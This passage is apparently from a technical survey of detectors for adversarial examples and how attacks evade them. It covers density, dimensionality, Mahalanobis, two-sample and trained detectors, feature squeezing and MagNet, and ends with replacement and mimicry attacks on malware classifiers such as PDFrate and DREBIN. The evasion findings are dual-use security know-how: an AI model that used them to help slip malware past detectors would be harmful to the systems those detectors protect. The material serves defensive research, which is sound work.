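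Another version puts the randomness inside the classifier. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, run the same input through a neural network *T* = 50 times, each time with a random selection of its units switched off. If *ŷᵢ* is the output vector on run *i*, the uncertainty is

*U*(*x*) = (1/*T*) Σ *ŷᵢ*ᵀ*ŷᵢ* − ((1/*T*) Σ *ŷᵢ*)ᵀ((1/*T*) Σ *ŷᵢ*)

which is the variance of the outputs. If all 50 runs give (1, 0), *U* is zero. If half give (1, 0) and half (0, 1), it is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A high value suggests that the input lies where the network has little to go on.

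### Density and distance inside the classifier

A neural network transforms its input in a series of layers, and each layer produces a vector of numbers called activations. Inputs of the same class tend to have similar activations, especially in later layers. Several detectors check whether an input's activations resemble those of the training examples.

**Kernel density.** Feinman and colleagues use the last hidden layer, whose activations are *φ*(*x*), and compute

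*K*(*x*) = Σ exp(−‖*φ*(*x*) − *φ*(*xᵢ*)‖² / *σ*²)

over the training examples *xᵢ* of the class that the classifier predicted. The bandwidth *σ* sets how quickly an example stops counting as the distance grows. A low total means the input has few close neighbours in its supposed class. The term that Biggio and colleagues gave attackers for mimicry has a similar form, but it uses input features rather than activations.

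Feinman and colleagues assume that adversarial examples lie off the "manifold", the thin region of the space around which real data cluster. An example far from the predicted class's part of the manifold has a low density. An example just beside it may have a higher density, so they also use the uncertainty *U*(*x*). They train a simple classifier, logistic regression, on the two numbers. On MNIST its area under the curve was 92.6%, which is the chance that it scores a random adversarial example as more suspicious than a random unaltered or noisy one.

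**Local intrinsic dimensionality.** This statistic measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius gives four times the area, and in a solid block it gives eight times the volume, so the growth rate reveals the dimension. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) estimates it from the distances *r₁* to *rₖ* between an input and its *k* nearest neighbours:

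LID(*x*) = −((1/*k*) Σ log(*rᵢ*/*rₖ*))⁻¹

The estimate is high when the neighbours are all roughly equally far away. It is about 1.7 for four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, and about 12.5 for four at distances 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4.

The paper's argument depends on small shifts in many features. Real data vary in only a few directions, but a perturbation attack may change every coordinate very slightly. This moves the input slightly off the data manifold, in directions where real data do not vary. The input's neighbours then appear to spread over a higher-dimensional region.

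To build the detector, the defender computes the estimate at every layer for normal inputs, noisy inputs and adversarial examples, then trains a classifier such as a logistic regression on the results. Samples of 100 training inputs and 20 neighbours were enough to tell adversarial examples from the others. The defender needs an attack to generate the adversarial examples for training. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, found the statistic ineffective when the adversarial examples came from a different model, which is how attackers have to craft them when they cannot inspect a security classifier.

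**Mahalanobis distance.** Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, assume that each class's activations form a bell-shaped cloud, with the same spread and correlations for every class. They compute

*D*(*x*) = (*φ*(*x*) − *μ*)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*φ*(*x*) − *μ*)

for each class, where *μ* is the mean activation vector of the class and *S* is the shared covariance matrix. The smallest value is the distance to the nearest class, and a large distance is suspicious.

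The matrix *S* makes the distance account for correlations between activations. Suppose two activations each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. An input that is 1 above the mean on both has a *D* of about 1.05. An input that is 1 above the mean on the first and 1 below on the second has a *D* of 20, although the two inputs are equally far from the mean in Euclidean distance.

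Lee and colleagues compute this distance at every layer and weight the results with a logistic regression. When 95% of normal CIFAR-10 images were accepted, their detector caught 95.8% of Carlini-Wagner examples, compared with 82.9% for local intrinsic dimensionality. A detector tuned on FGSM alone also detected the more complex attacks they tried.

### Two-sample tests and trained detectors

A two-sample test takes a batch of inputs and asks whether it could have come from the same source as a batch of known data. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, use the maximum mean discrepancy,

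MMD = max [(1/*n*) Σ *f*(*xᵢ*) − (1/*m*) Σ *f*(*uⱼ*)]

where the *xᵢ* are *n* inputs from one batch, the *uⱼ* are *m* inputs from the other, and the maximum runs over a family of functions *f*. If the batches have the same distribution, no function in the family should have a very different average on one than on the other. The test computes a p-value, the probability of a discrepancy at least this large if the distributions were the same. It rejects that assumption if the p-value is below 0.05.

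The test assumes only that adversarial examples as a group have a different distribution from the known data. It does not identify which inputs in the batch are adversarial.

The most direct alternative is to train a second classifier on known attacks. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attach a small network to one of the classifier's layers. Its output *p* is the estimated probability that the input is adversarial. They train it to minimise

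−[*a* log *p* + (1 − *a*) log(1 − *p*)]

where *a* is 1 for adversarial examples and 0 for the originals. The defender chooses the value of *p* above which an input counts as adversarial. The detectors generalised to attacks that were similar to the one used in training or weaker. *MagNet* describes a difficulty with this approach: training on slight perturbations caused many false positives, and training on large ones left slight perturbations undetected.

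Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017), in *SafetyNet*, tried to make trained detectors generalise better by simplifying what they receive. They convert activations in a late layer into a code *c*, which in the simplest version records only whether each unit exceeds a threshold. The detector then computes

*F*(*c*) = Σ *αᵢaᵢ* exp(−‖*c* − *cᵢ*‖² / 2*σ*²) + *b*

where the *cᵢ* are codes from training examples, the *aᵢ* are their labels (+1 or −1), and *αᵢ* and *b* are constants learned in training. The sign of *F* decides whether the input counts as adversarial. This detector handled unfamiliar attacks more reliably than the design by Metzen and colleagues. Adversarial examples that barely crossed the classifier's boundary were still harder to detect than those the classifier mislabelled with high confidence.

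### Grosse and colleagues on malware features

Grosse and colleagues were unusual in testing such methods on malware data as well as images. For malware, they used the DREBIN dataset of 129,013 Android apps, of which 5,560 are malicious, and reduced its 545,333 yes/no features to 955. They also used MNIST images and a medical dataset with five numeric features.

They first measured how far each attack shifted the MNIST data. Two unaltered sets of images had an MMD of 0.105. FGSM raised it to 0.281 at ε = 0.07 and to 0.603 at ε = 0.275. JSMA, which changed about 20 pixels, gave only 0.14, and a decision-tree attack that changed about one pixel gave 0.1, no more than unaltered data. Blurring the images, a harmless alteration, gave 1.021, more than any of these attacks, so a high MMD shows that the data have changed but not that an attacker changed them.

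They then ran the two-sample test 200 times for each setting and called an attack "confidently detected" if all 200 runs rejected the batch. Unaltered batches passed about 95% of the time. The smallest batches that met this standard, among the sizes tried, were:

| Attack | Kind of change | MNIST | DREBIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | shifts every feature | 50 | 50 |
| Attack on a support vector machine | similar to FGSM | 10 | 10 |
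| JSMA | about 16 pixels, or 2 app features | 100 | 50 |
| Attack on a decision tree | 1 pixel, or 2 app features | not detected at 500 | 50 |

Only the last two rows describe plausible changes to DREBIN features. FGSM and the support vector machine attack produce fractional values for features that can only be 0 or 1, and a simple validity check would catch those without any statistics.

The DREBIN result for JSMA suggests that sparse replacement can be detected, even when it changes only two of 955 features. But the test needed a batch of 50 altered apps, and it became less reliable when Grosse and colleagues mixed in benign data. A single altered app submitted among many ordinary ones would therefore be hard to detect.

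To judge single inputs, Grosse and colleagues added an outlier class to the classifier. They trained a first model, made adversarial examples against it, and trained a second model with those examples labelled as outliers. The training batches were two-thirds legitimate and one-third adversarial. The detector flags an input whenever the outlier class gets the highest score, so it needs no separate threshold.

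On MNIST the extra class caught at least 99.78% of FGSM examples for ε of 0.2 or more, and 83.76% of JSMA examples. The classifier's accuracy on unaltered images fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%, and it labelled about 0.5% of these images as outliers.

On DREBIN, the extra training also reduced accuracy only slightly, by about 0.2 percentage points from 97.7%, but Grosse and colleagues saw no increase in robustness. Before the training, JSMA fooled the classifier 99.991% of the time by changing 2.3 features on average. Afterwards, it had to change 5.8. Their paper reports this as a 150% increase, but 5.8 features is still only 0.6% of the total.

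To see whether the problem was the yes/no features or the strength of the attack, they tried a version of JSMA that was worse at choosing features. It initially needed 6.6 changes to fool the classifier, but after they trained the classifier on its examples, it failed even with 90. The outlier class can therefore work on yes/no features, but the result depended heavily on how well the attacker chose which ones to change.

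The medical data, which has a few numeric features, also gave mixed results. Against the strongest FGSM setting, a logistic regression with an outlier class still mislabelled 87.2% of adversarial examples, while a small neural network mislabelled 0.7%.

On MNIST, Grosse and colleagues trained the outlier class on one of two attacks, JSMA or FGSM, and tested it on the other. After training on JSMA, which changes a small number of pixels, the classifier detected 96.6% of FGSM examples at ε = 0.275. After training on FGSM, which shifts every pixel, it put only 9.63% of JSMA examples in the outlier class and mislabelled the other 90.37%. They did not repeat the comparison on DREBIN, so these results are evidence only about images.

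The outlier class did better when the attacker worked on a substitute model. On DREBIN it caught 98.6% of JSMA examples made against a substitute without an outlier class, and only 0.8% fooled the classifier. When the substitute had an outlier class too, the defence caught 47.1%, and 35.8% fooled the classifier. Knowing about the defence was thus enough for an attacker to regain much of the attack's success rate. The paper notes that later work defeated its approach with stronger, optimisation-based attacks.

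All of these attacks changed feature values without building any apps, and Grosse and colleagues deliberately ignored whether the altered apps would still work. They also let the attacker change any feature, which they say is why 2.3 changes were enough when earlier work needed far more. A real attacker might need more changes, which could make the altered apps easier to detect.

### Recent evaluations

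Researchers still use these methods as baselines. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) compares a new detector of adversarial images with local intrinsic dimensionality and Mahalanobis distance. The new detector did worse than Mahalanobis distance in some of the harder cases, including Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool attacks on a dataset with 100 classes.

Work on security data uses several of the same ideas. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* applies the rounding step of feature squeezing to malware classification. *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection* (2026) compares MMD and other measures computed from the classifier's outputs with two standard statistics for spotting drift, the gradual change in data over time. Its dataset contains 57,293 malicious and 77,142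 benign Windows programs, each with 2,381 features. It also studies how an attacker's choices affect the tradeoff between successful evasion and the risk of detection.

In intrusion detection, *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) uses a design close to the outlier class. It combines several models trained to classify traffic as normal, attack or adversarial, then identifies the type of attack in a second stage. Alatawi tested it against eight evasion attacks, including JSMA, on a dataset of network flows with twenty categories of malicious traffic. The average share of adversarial examples labelled normal fell from 41% to 3%.

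That is a large improvement, but an average over eight attacks can hide a weakness against one of them. Alatawi also made every adversarial example against a single substitute network and then tried it on the other models. Grosse and colleagues got their best DREBIN results with an outlier class in the same kind of test, but that defense failed when the attacker could target the classifier directly.

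## Why replaced values pass these detectors, and when they are caught

An invented classifier with four features, each between 0 and 1, shows why a detector can catch one kind of change and miss another. Its score and malicious probability are

score(*x*) = 40(*x₁* + *x₂* − *x₃* − *x₄*) − 50

*p*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−score(*x*)))

so high values of *x₁* and *x₂* count towards "malicious", high values of *x₃* and *x₄* count towards "benign", and the label changes where the score crosses zero. The attacker starts with the malicious input (0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.2). Its score is 40 × 1.4 − 50 = 6, which gives a malicious probability of 0.998.

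Suppose the attacker shifts every feature by 0.04 in the direction that lowers the score. The input becomes (0.86, 0.76, 0.14, 0.24), the score falls to −0.4 and the probability to 0.40, so the classifier labels it benign. A feature-squeezing detector that rounds to one decimal place recovers the original input exactly, and the probability returns to 0.998. Rounding changes the probability of each of the two classes by about 0.60, so the squeezing score is 1.19 out of a maximum of 2, and the detector flags the input.

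Now suppose the attacker replaces only *x₁*, setting it to 0.1, a typical benign value. The score of (0.1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.2) is −26. Every value already has one decimal place, so rounding changes nothing. The classifier gives the same output before and after rounding, so the squeezing score is zero, and a threshold low enough to flag this input would flag every input.

The defender can add a density check for inputs that the classifier labels benign. Let the typical benign input be *c* = (0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.7), and let the density be

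*K*(*x*) = exp(−‖*x* − *c*‖² / (2 × 0.5²))

which is 1 at the benign centre and falls towards 0 with distance. The input with one replaced value differs from *c* by (0, 0.6, −0.7, −0.5), a squared distance of 1.10, so its density is exp(−2.2) = 0.11. With a threshold of 0.2, the two detectors give these results:

| Input | Score | Malicious probability | Probability after rounding | Density | Flagged by |
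|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 0.998 | 0.998 | not checked | already labelled malicious |
| All four features shifted by 0.04 | −0.4 | 0.40 | 0.998 | 0.05 | rounding and density |
| *x₁* replaced | −26 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.11 | density |
| All four features replaced (full mimicry) | −98 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 1 | neither |

The attacker does not need full mimicry. Replacing only *x₁* and *x₃* with benign values gives a density of 0.30, which passes both checks. The defender could raise the threshold, but would then flag more benign inputs that lie some way from the centre.

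The attacker may also have less freedom than this. If the malicious payload fixes *x₁* and *x₂* at 0.9 and 0.8, the best remaining move is to replace *x₃* and *x₄*, giving (0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7). This fools the classifier easily, with a score of −42, but the density check flags it because its density is 0.14. How well replacement works against this check therefore depends heavily on which features the attacker can change.

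### Rounding and smoothing

Making the input coarser should not remove a value copied from a real benign object, since that value is as ordinary as any other in the data.

Xu and colleagues measured how often squeezing alone restored the correct label. On MNIST, rounding each pixel to black or white restored it for every L-infinity Carlini-Wagner example but for none of the L0 examples, which change a few pixels by nearly their full range. On CIFAR-10, rounding to four bits restored it for 69 to 74% of the L-infinity examples and 7 to 10% of the L0 ones. The detector still caught a little over half of the L0 examples on MNIST, so squeezing must have changed the classifier's probabilities for those examples without correcting the label.

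Rounding can also miss an ordinary shift that is large enough. In the invented classifier, shifting all four features by 0.06 gives (0.84, 0.74, 0.16, 0.26), which scores −3.6. Rounding changes this to (0.8, 0.7, 0.2, 0.3), which scores −10. The rounded input is further on the benign side, and the squeezing score is only 0.05.

Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, found both effects in real image classifiers. They used the elastic-net attack (EAD), which adds an L1 penalty to the L2 version of Carlini-Wagner:

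minimise *c* · *f*(*x* + *d*) + ‖*d*‖₂² + β‖*d*‖₁

Here *f* falls as the classifier moves towards the wrong label, *c* sets the weight of *f*, and β sets the weight of the L1 penalty. The penalty resets pixels that have changed only slightly to their original values, so the attack changes fewer pixels. When β is zero, the method is the ordinary L2 attack. A separate "confidence" setting controls how far the wrong class must score above the others.

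They tested 100 images from each dataset against the combination of squeezers and the thresholds that Xu and colleagues had used. These are the results when any wrong label counted as a success:

| Dataset | Confidence setting | L2 attack: success | Elastic-net attack: success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0% | 24% |
| MNIST | 20 | 15% | 80% |
| MNIST | 40 | 87% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32% | 46% |
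| CIFAR-10 | 30 | 78% | 78% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 96% | 94% |

Xu and colleagues had used a confidence of 10. On MNIST at that setting, the elastic-net examples had about half the summed change of the L2 examples but a larger maximum change, 0.88 of a pixel's full range compared with 0.57. Such concentrated changes are close to sparse replacement, and they clearly helped at low and moderate confidence.

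The CIFAR-10 results are weaker evidence about replacement, because attack strength explains them at least as well as sparsity does. The largest pixel change averaged only 0.08 at a confidence of 10, and the advantage of concentrating the changes disappeared at a confidence of 30. Sharma and Chen also tried a repeated version of FGSM, which shifts pixels all over the image, and it got past the CIFAR-10 detector every time with shifts of up to 0.07 per pixel.

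### Reconstruction

In the invented example, a very simple autoencoder might encode each input as one number, its position along the line between the malicious starting point and the benign centre, and reconstruct it as the nearest point on that line. The reconstruction errors would be 0.01 for the 0.04 shift, 0.64 for the input with only *x₁* replaced, and 0 for full mimicry.

The change that rounding missed is therefore the easiest to detect by reconstruction. In both typical inputs, *x₁* and *x₂* are either both high or both low. Replacing *x₁* alone pairs a low value with a high one, and the autoencoder cannot reconstruct that combination. Even the two replacements that passed the density check leave a reconstruction error of 0.63.

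Sparse attacks did well against MagNet, even though it relies partly on reconstruction error, which ought to help catch them. In *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) made adversarial examples from 1,000 MNIST images and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images without using knowledge of the defence. At the best settings for each attack, about 90% of elastic-net examples on MNIST got past MagNet, compared with 10% of L2 examples. On CIFAR-10 the rates were 80% and 52%.

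On MNIST, the successful elastic-net examples were farther from their originals than the few successful L2 examples, with average Euclidean distances of 2.80 and 1.48. A gap between MagNet's two parts seems to explain their success. Lu and colleagues found that at confidence settings between about 10 and 20, the examples were too strong for the rebuilding step to correct but not yet unusual enough for the detector to catch. The elastic-net attack did best at a setting of 15.

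Adding detectors that compare the classifier's outputs before and after the autoencoder rebuilds the input improved the defence. On MNIST, the elastic-net attack's highest success rate fell from 90% to 56%. Giving the autoencoder more capacity without those detectors did not help, and the attack succeeded 94% of the time. Training the autoencoder to minimise L1 instead of L2 error also left it vulnerable.

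These numbers come from versions of MagNet that the researchers trained themselves, because they could not reproduce the original paper's results. The contrast between the two attacks is more reliable than the exact rates.

### Noise and distance from the boundary

Many standard attacks stop just past the classifier's decision boundary, since going further would make the change larger. A detector can exploit this by adding noise. Suppose a defender adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each feature of the invented classifier, which gives the score a standard deviation of 4. The 0.04 shift left the score at −0.4, so about 46% of its noisy copies return to "malicious". Replacing *x₁* left the score at −26, 6.5 standard deviations from the boundary, so practically no copies return.

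The published noise test averages raw scores instead of counting labels. In a classifier with a linear score, like this one, noise leaves the average unchanged, so the test would miss both inputs. The test works on neural networks when the score is curved around an adversarial example, so that noise in most directions moves the score back towards the true class.

Replacing values sometimes leaves an input close to the decision boundary. In Xu and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, JSMA examples fooled the classifier with an average confidence of only 40 to 43%, compared with about 98% for L0 Carlini-Wagner examples. An attacker who replaces as few values as possible may produce an input that barely fools the classifier. *Detecting Patch Adversarial Attacks with Image Residuals* tests an extreme case, in which the attack changes a single pixel. The paper's main detector caught 60% of the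 successful examples. When the defender also rejected images that the classifier labelled with too little confidence, only two of 300 got through.

### Density, dimension and trained detectors

Density and distance checks are the natural defence against a value that is valid on its own but out of place. They struggle when the attacker takes many values from benign data, because they measure resemblance to that data, which this copying increases. If an altered file has the same feature vector as a real benign file, no detector that reads only that vector can distinguish them. A two-sample test on a batch of such vectors would fail for the same reason, provided the attacker copied a representative sample.

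Copying a benign vector should not raise the local intrinsic dimensionality either. Replacing a few values might raise it, depending on which neighbours the altered input has.

Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, compared sparse and dense changes. On CIFAR-10 at the lowest confidence, the detector caught 89% of L2 Carlini-Wagner examples but only 43% of elastic-net examples, even though they trained it on the attack being tested. It caught 65% when a variant of the elastic-net attack chose the final example by L1 size alone. On MNIST, it caught 58 to 60% of examples from each attack.

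The effect of sparsity on CIFAR-10 did not last as attack confidence rose, and the detector became less effective against both kinds of change. At a confidence of 20, it caught 43% of L2 examples and 47% of elastic-net examples. Even when trained on a mixture of confidence levels, it caught less than 45% of examples from every attack on both datasets.

A detector trained only on small shifts may learn little that applies to replaced values, as Grosse and colleagues found with their outlier class on MNIST.

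### Image patches

Patches provide a cleaner test of large replacement because an experimenter can fix the mask's size and vary only how much the pixels inside it may change. *Detecting Patch Adversarial Attacks with Image Residuals* did this on CIFAR-10, with patches covering at most 6.25% of the image. It compared three detectors: the classifier's confidence, local intrinsic dimensionality, and a network that examines the "residual", which is the image minus a smoothed copy of itself.

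The last three columns give the area under the curve, where 50% is no better than guessing.

| Largest change per pixel | Attack success | Confidence | Local intrinsic dimensionality | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% of the range | 16% | 89% | 81% | 93% |
| 6% | 26% | 83% | 77% | 98% |
| 25% | 63% | 61% | 63% | 99.95% |
| no limit | 82% | 46% | 64% | 99.99% |

The confidence detector did worse than guessing because the classifier was often more certain about patched images than about unaltered ones. The detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality would have had to flag 89% of unaltered images to catch 95% of the unlimited patches.

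The residual detector improved as the changes grew, while the dimensionality detector got worse. Both were trained only on the two faintest kinds of patch, so their training data cannot explain the difference. Unlike a faint patch, which blends in, an unrestricted patch leaves sharp edges and textures in the residual.

A patch can disrupt a model without containing a computed pattern. *Detect and Suppress* (2026) studied a model that controls a robot arm from camera images, and inserted an ordinary picture of a robot gripper into its view. In the two settings tested, the robot completed 30.4% and 4.4% of its tasks with this picture, compared with 46.8% and 26.0% with a patch optimised by an attack algorithm.

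A detector that looks for traces of optimisation would find nothing in such a picture. But the detector in *Detect and Suppress*, which was trained on images with the gripper patch, worked well enough to raise task completion to 46.4% and 33.6%. A defence that was told exactly when the patch was present achieved 50.0% and 31.8%. The defenders knew which picture to expect, so the experiment gives little indication of how their detector would handle an unfamiliar one.

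### When larger changes are easier to find

A large change leaves more evidence than a small one, so the detectors that missed replaced values may have measured the wrong thing. The residual detector's results support this serious objection to the idea that replacement evades detection.

Zuo, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting the Inherent Limitation of L0 Adversarial Examples*, argue that an attack that may alter only a few pixels has to alter them a lot, and that the altered pixels tend to be isolated. In their example, a pixel's colour values go from (0.32, 0.56, 0.62) to (0.33, 0.55, 0.96), and the last value stands out. They find such extreme, isolated values, fill them in from the surrounding pixels, and train a network to compare the image before and after.

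On CIFAR-10, this detector caught 97.1% of L0 Carlini-Wagner examples and 99.7% of JSMA examples, with a reportedly low false positive rate. After training on JSMA examples alone, it still caught 99.4% of the Carlini-Wagner examples.

Another experiment by Zuo and colleagues shows how much detection depends on what is compared. Rounding, the weak step in feature squeezing, had detected 4.1% of examples when the detector compared only the classifier's outputs. With the same rounding, their trained network compared the images themselves and detected 99.6%, so the input contained evidence that did not show up in the classifier's outputs.

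Hayes, in *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking*, observed that compact patches concentrate the influence on a classifier's decision in one small area, whereas an ordinary image usually has several influential areas. His defence finds unusually dense areas of influence and masks them. For one attack with patches covering 2% of the image, it restored the correct label in 98% of cases.

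Hayes then let the attacker spread the same number of altered pixels over the whole image, and the defence's success rate fell to 4.6%. The defence also made the classifier mislabel 12% of unaltered images. The defence relied on the patch being compact, which only the experiment's rules required.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Localized Adversarial Examples*, remove the region that contributes most to the classifier's decision and check how far the predicted label falls in the ranking of all labels. They report catching more than 93% of patches in photographs of everyday scenes at a 6% false positive rate, although their detailed results fall to about 80% in several settings. The detection rate was 73% for adversarial eyeglasses, which Liu and colleagues use as their example of replacement.

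An older patch detector, SentiNet, caught only 0.7% of the eyeglasses. It tests whether a suspicious object also fools the classifier when placed in other images. Each pair of glasses worked for only one person, so SentiNet classified it as harmless. Li and colleagues did better by measuring what happened within the same image.

A detector tuned to one kind of patch can fail when attackers adapt. Liang, Li and Huang (2021), in *We Can Always Catch You*, studied patches that hide people from a system that finds objects in images. They noticed that the patch pixels had an unusually strong influence on the "person" class, and greyed out the 15% of pixels with the most influence. The system then found 46 of 50 people it had missed. They then designed patches without this signature, which evaded the defence, and turned to checking for inconsistency between parts of an image and the whole.

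An attacker can also get past a good detector by trying repeatedly. In *Detecting Patch Adversarial Attacks with Image Residuals*, an attacker who knew nothing about the detector tried an unlimited patch at every possible position. For 92% of images, the patch escaped detection in at least one position. Requiring higher classifier confidence protected about half the images, but raised the false positive rate to 17%.

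### Small perturbations can pass too

The other main objection is that attackers do not need to replace values. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors from seven papers and defeated all of them with L2 perturbations. They first tested each detector with their standard attack, which was not designed to evade detection, and then designed an attack that minimised the change while fooling both the classifier and the detector.

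Kernel density shows how this works. To the attacker's goal they added a penalty,

max(−log *K*(*x′*) − ε, 0)

where *K*(*x′*) is the density of the altered input and ε is the median value of −log *K* in the training data. The penalty disappears once the altered input has a higher density than half of the training examples.

On MNIST, the attack's average distance from the original rose from 2.05 against an undefended classifier to 3.81 when it evaded the density detector, and at that distance people could begin to notice the changes. On CIFAR-10, the standard adversarial example already had a higher density than the original for 80% of images, so this attack wasn't necessary.

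In the invented example, by contrast, an attacker has to move at least 0.42 in Euclidean distance to reach a density of 0.2, about five times the length of the 0.04 shift. The density check works there because it uses the input features directly. A neural network can turn a small change in the input into a large change in its activations, so a density check on the activations may not offer the same protection.

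The other detectors varied in how much harder they made the attack:

- **Outlier class.** The version by Grosse and colleagues caught 98.5% of standard Carlini-Wagner examples on MNIST. When the attack targeted the defended classifier directly, it succeeded every time, and the average distance rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.
- **Two-sample test.** It could not distinguish standard Carlini-Wagner examples from natural images, even with batches of 100 on MNIST or 10,000 on CIFAR-10.
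- **Network attached to a layer.** The detector by Metzen and colleagues caught 81% of standard examples on CIFAR-10, but flagged 28% of natural images. An attack designed around it defeated it completely.
- **Uncertainty under random switching of units.** This was the strongest of the ten. It caught 95% of standard examples on CIFAR-10, and an attacker who knew about it had to make changes about five times as large. The attack still fooled it 98% of the time, and the altered CIFAR-10 images looked normal.

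Carlini and Wagner also found that one detector worked on MNIST because the images have blank borders. Adversarial examples had faint marks in border pixels that are almost always zero in natural images. The same detector showed no difference between adversarial and natural images on CIFAR-10, and an attacker on MNIST could evade it by leaving the border unchanged. Security data contain many features that are nearly always zero, so a detector could learn a similar shortcut from them.

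Hosseini and colleagues defeated the noise test with changes of at most 3% of the pixel range. They first looked for perturbations that survive noise, but in most settings the test still caught about half or more of these. They then made the classifier's raw scores, with and without noise, match the average scores of benign images, which cut detection to 2.2% or less at a 5% false positive rate. They call this attack mimicry, though it copies the classifier's outputs and barely changes the input. A detector trained on these examples caught 62.7% of them, but only 1.7% after they adapted the attack again.

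Attackers can often evade a detector without access to it. *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) describes an attacker who trains a separate copy of MagNet, makes adversarial examples that get past the copy, and uses them against the original. Carlini and Wagner used the same approach against the outlier class on MNIST and succeeded 98% of the time.

Replacement may therefore matter most for attackers who know little about the detector. The hypothetical attacker who copied benign values needed no information about either check, and Lu and colleagues got past MagNet without using any information about it. Small perturbations usually had to be stronger than the standard ones, or designed with the detector in mind, to evade detection.

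### Tests on security data

The experiments on squeezing, MagNet, local intrinsic dimensionality and patches all used images, and some of their results depend on properties that security data lack. Zuo and colleagues fill in altered pixels from the surrounding ones, and Hayes looks for compact regions, but the features of a file or a flow have no spatial layout. Li and colleagues measure how many places a label falls in a ranking of a thousand or more labels, whereas a classifier that chooses between malicious and benign has only two labels to rank.

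Rounding cannot detect changes to yes/no features. A permission encoded as 0 or 1 stays the same when rounded to any number of bits, so the squeezing score is zero for every valid input, altered or not.

Checks on density, extreme values and combinations of features carry over more easily. A PDF file in which one keyword appears 100 times, as in Biggio and colleagues' attack on a linear classifier, could fail a simple range check. A file as big as a large benign program but with the code structure of a tiny one might fail a check on combinations. Both checks would also flag some unusual but legitimate files.

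Tests by Grosse and colleagues on Android apps and by Alatawi on network flows provide some direct evidence from security data, but neither compared a small shift with a large replacement in the same numeric features, such as file size or flow duration.

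## Replacement attacks on malware classifiers

The most detailed tests of replacement on malware used PDF files and Android apps. In the four main studies, published between 2012 and 2020, researchers altered malicious files or their feature vectors and tested them on a classifier. None of these experiments included an adversarial-example detector, so the results measure only how well replaced values fool the classifier. But several of the studies also describe the altered files, which gives some idea of what information would have been available to such a detector.

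### Replacing six features of a PDF file

*Malicious PDF Detection using Metadata and Structural Features* (Smutz and Stavrou, 2012) describes the classifier behind PDFrate, an online service that scores PDF files. The classifier uses 202 features, such as the number of fonts, the number of JavaScript markers and the length of the author's name. It computes them by searching the file's raw bytes for text patterns, without parsing the file as a PDF reader would. The classifier is a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, and a file's score is the share of trees that classify it as malicious.

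In a test with a threshold of half the votes, the classifier missed 10 of 5,000 malicious files and mislabelled 4 of 5,000 benign ones, an error rate of 0.14%.

They then simulated an attacker who knows which features matter most. In the feature vectors of the malicious files, they replaced the six features that most influenced accuracy. The new values were random draws from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the benign files.

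| Features replaced | Error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.14% |
| Number of fonts | 12.26% |
| + number of JavaScript markers | 17.04% |
| + mismatch between markers that open and close data streams | 20.01% |
| + number of a second kind of JavaScript marker | 20.07% |
| + position of the last layout box | 22.18% |
| + total pixels in images | 22.30% |

Replacing the font count alone caused more than half of the increase in errors. These error rates appear to cover all 10,000 files, and the benign half had not changed, so the share of malicious files that the classifier missed must have been about twice as high, roughly 45% with all six features replaced.

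When Smutz and Stavrou removed the same six features and retrained the classifier, its error rate was only 0.29%, because the other 196 features contained nearly all the necessary information. Falsifying the font count greatly reduced the original classifier's accuracy because many of its trees relied on that feature, even though training without it would have made little difference.

This experiment produced no PDF files, and Smutz and Stavrou acknowledge that some of the altered vectors may be inconsistent or illogical. A normal distribution can produce a font count of −3.7, for example, which a simple validity check would catch. Drawing each value separately would also break any usual relationship between the six features, so checking combinations of values might have caught many of the remaining vectors.

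As a remedy, they also tried putting the same kind of false values into part of the training data. Without this, the attack produced an error rate of 26.12% in this experiment. Altering 1% of the training data reduced that to 1.13%, while the error rate on unaltered files rose only from 0.14% to 0.16%.

### Mimicry with working PDF files

Šrndić and Laskov (2014), in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, attacked the PDFrate service itself with working PDF files. They could compute 135 of its 202 features and change 68, 33 of which they could only increase. Their software added content that PDF readers ignore but PDFrate counts using text patterns.

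The attack started with 100 malicious files from PDFrate's own training data, which should have made evasion harder. PDFrate gave all but three of them a score of 100%. After the files were altered, a separate analysis service confirmed that every exploit still worked.

They compared two attacks. The mimicry attack picks a benign file and moves every changeable feature as close as possible to that file's value. They tried 30 benign files for each malicious one and submitted the version that scored lowest on their own classifier. The gradient attack, developed by Biggio and colleagues, lowers a classifier's score while staying close to benign examples. It needs a score that varies smoothly, which a random forest does not provide, so they computed it against a support vector machine as a substitute.

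The table gives the median PDFrate score of the altered files.

| What the attacker knows | Mimicry | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|
| Features only | 42% | 34% |
| Features and type of classifier | 37% | not run |
| Features and training data | between 28% and 42% | 29% |
| All three | 28% | not run |

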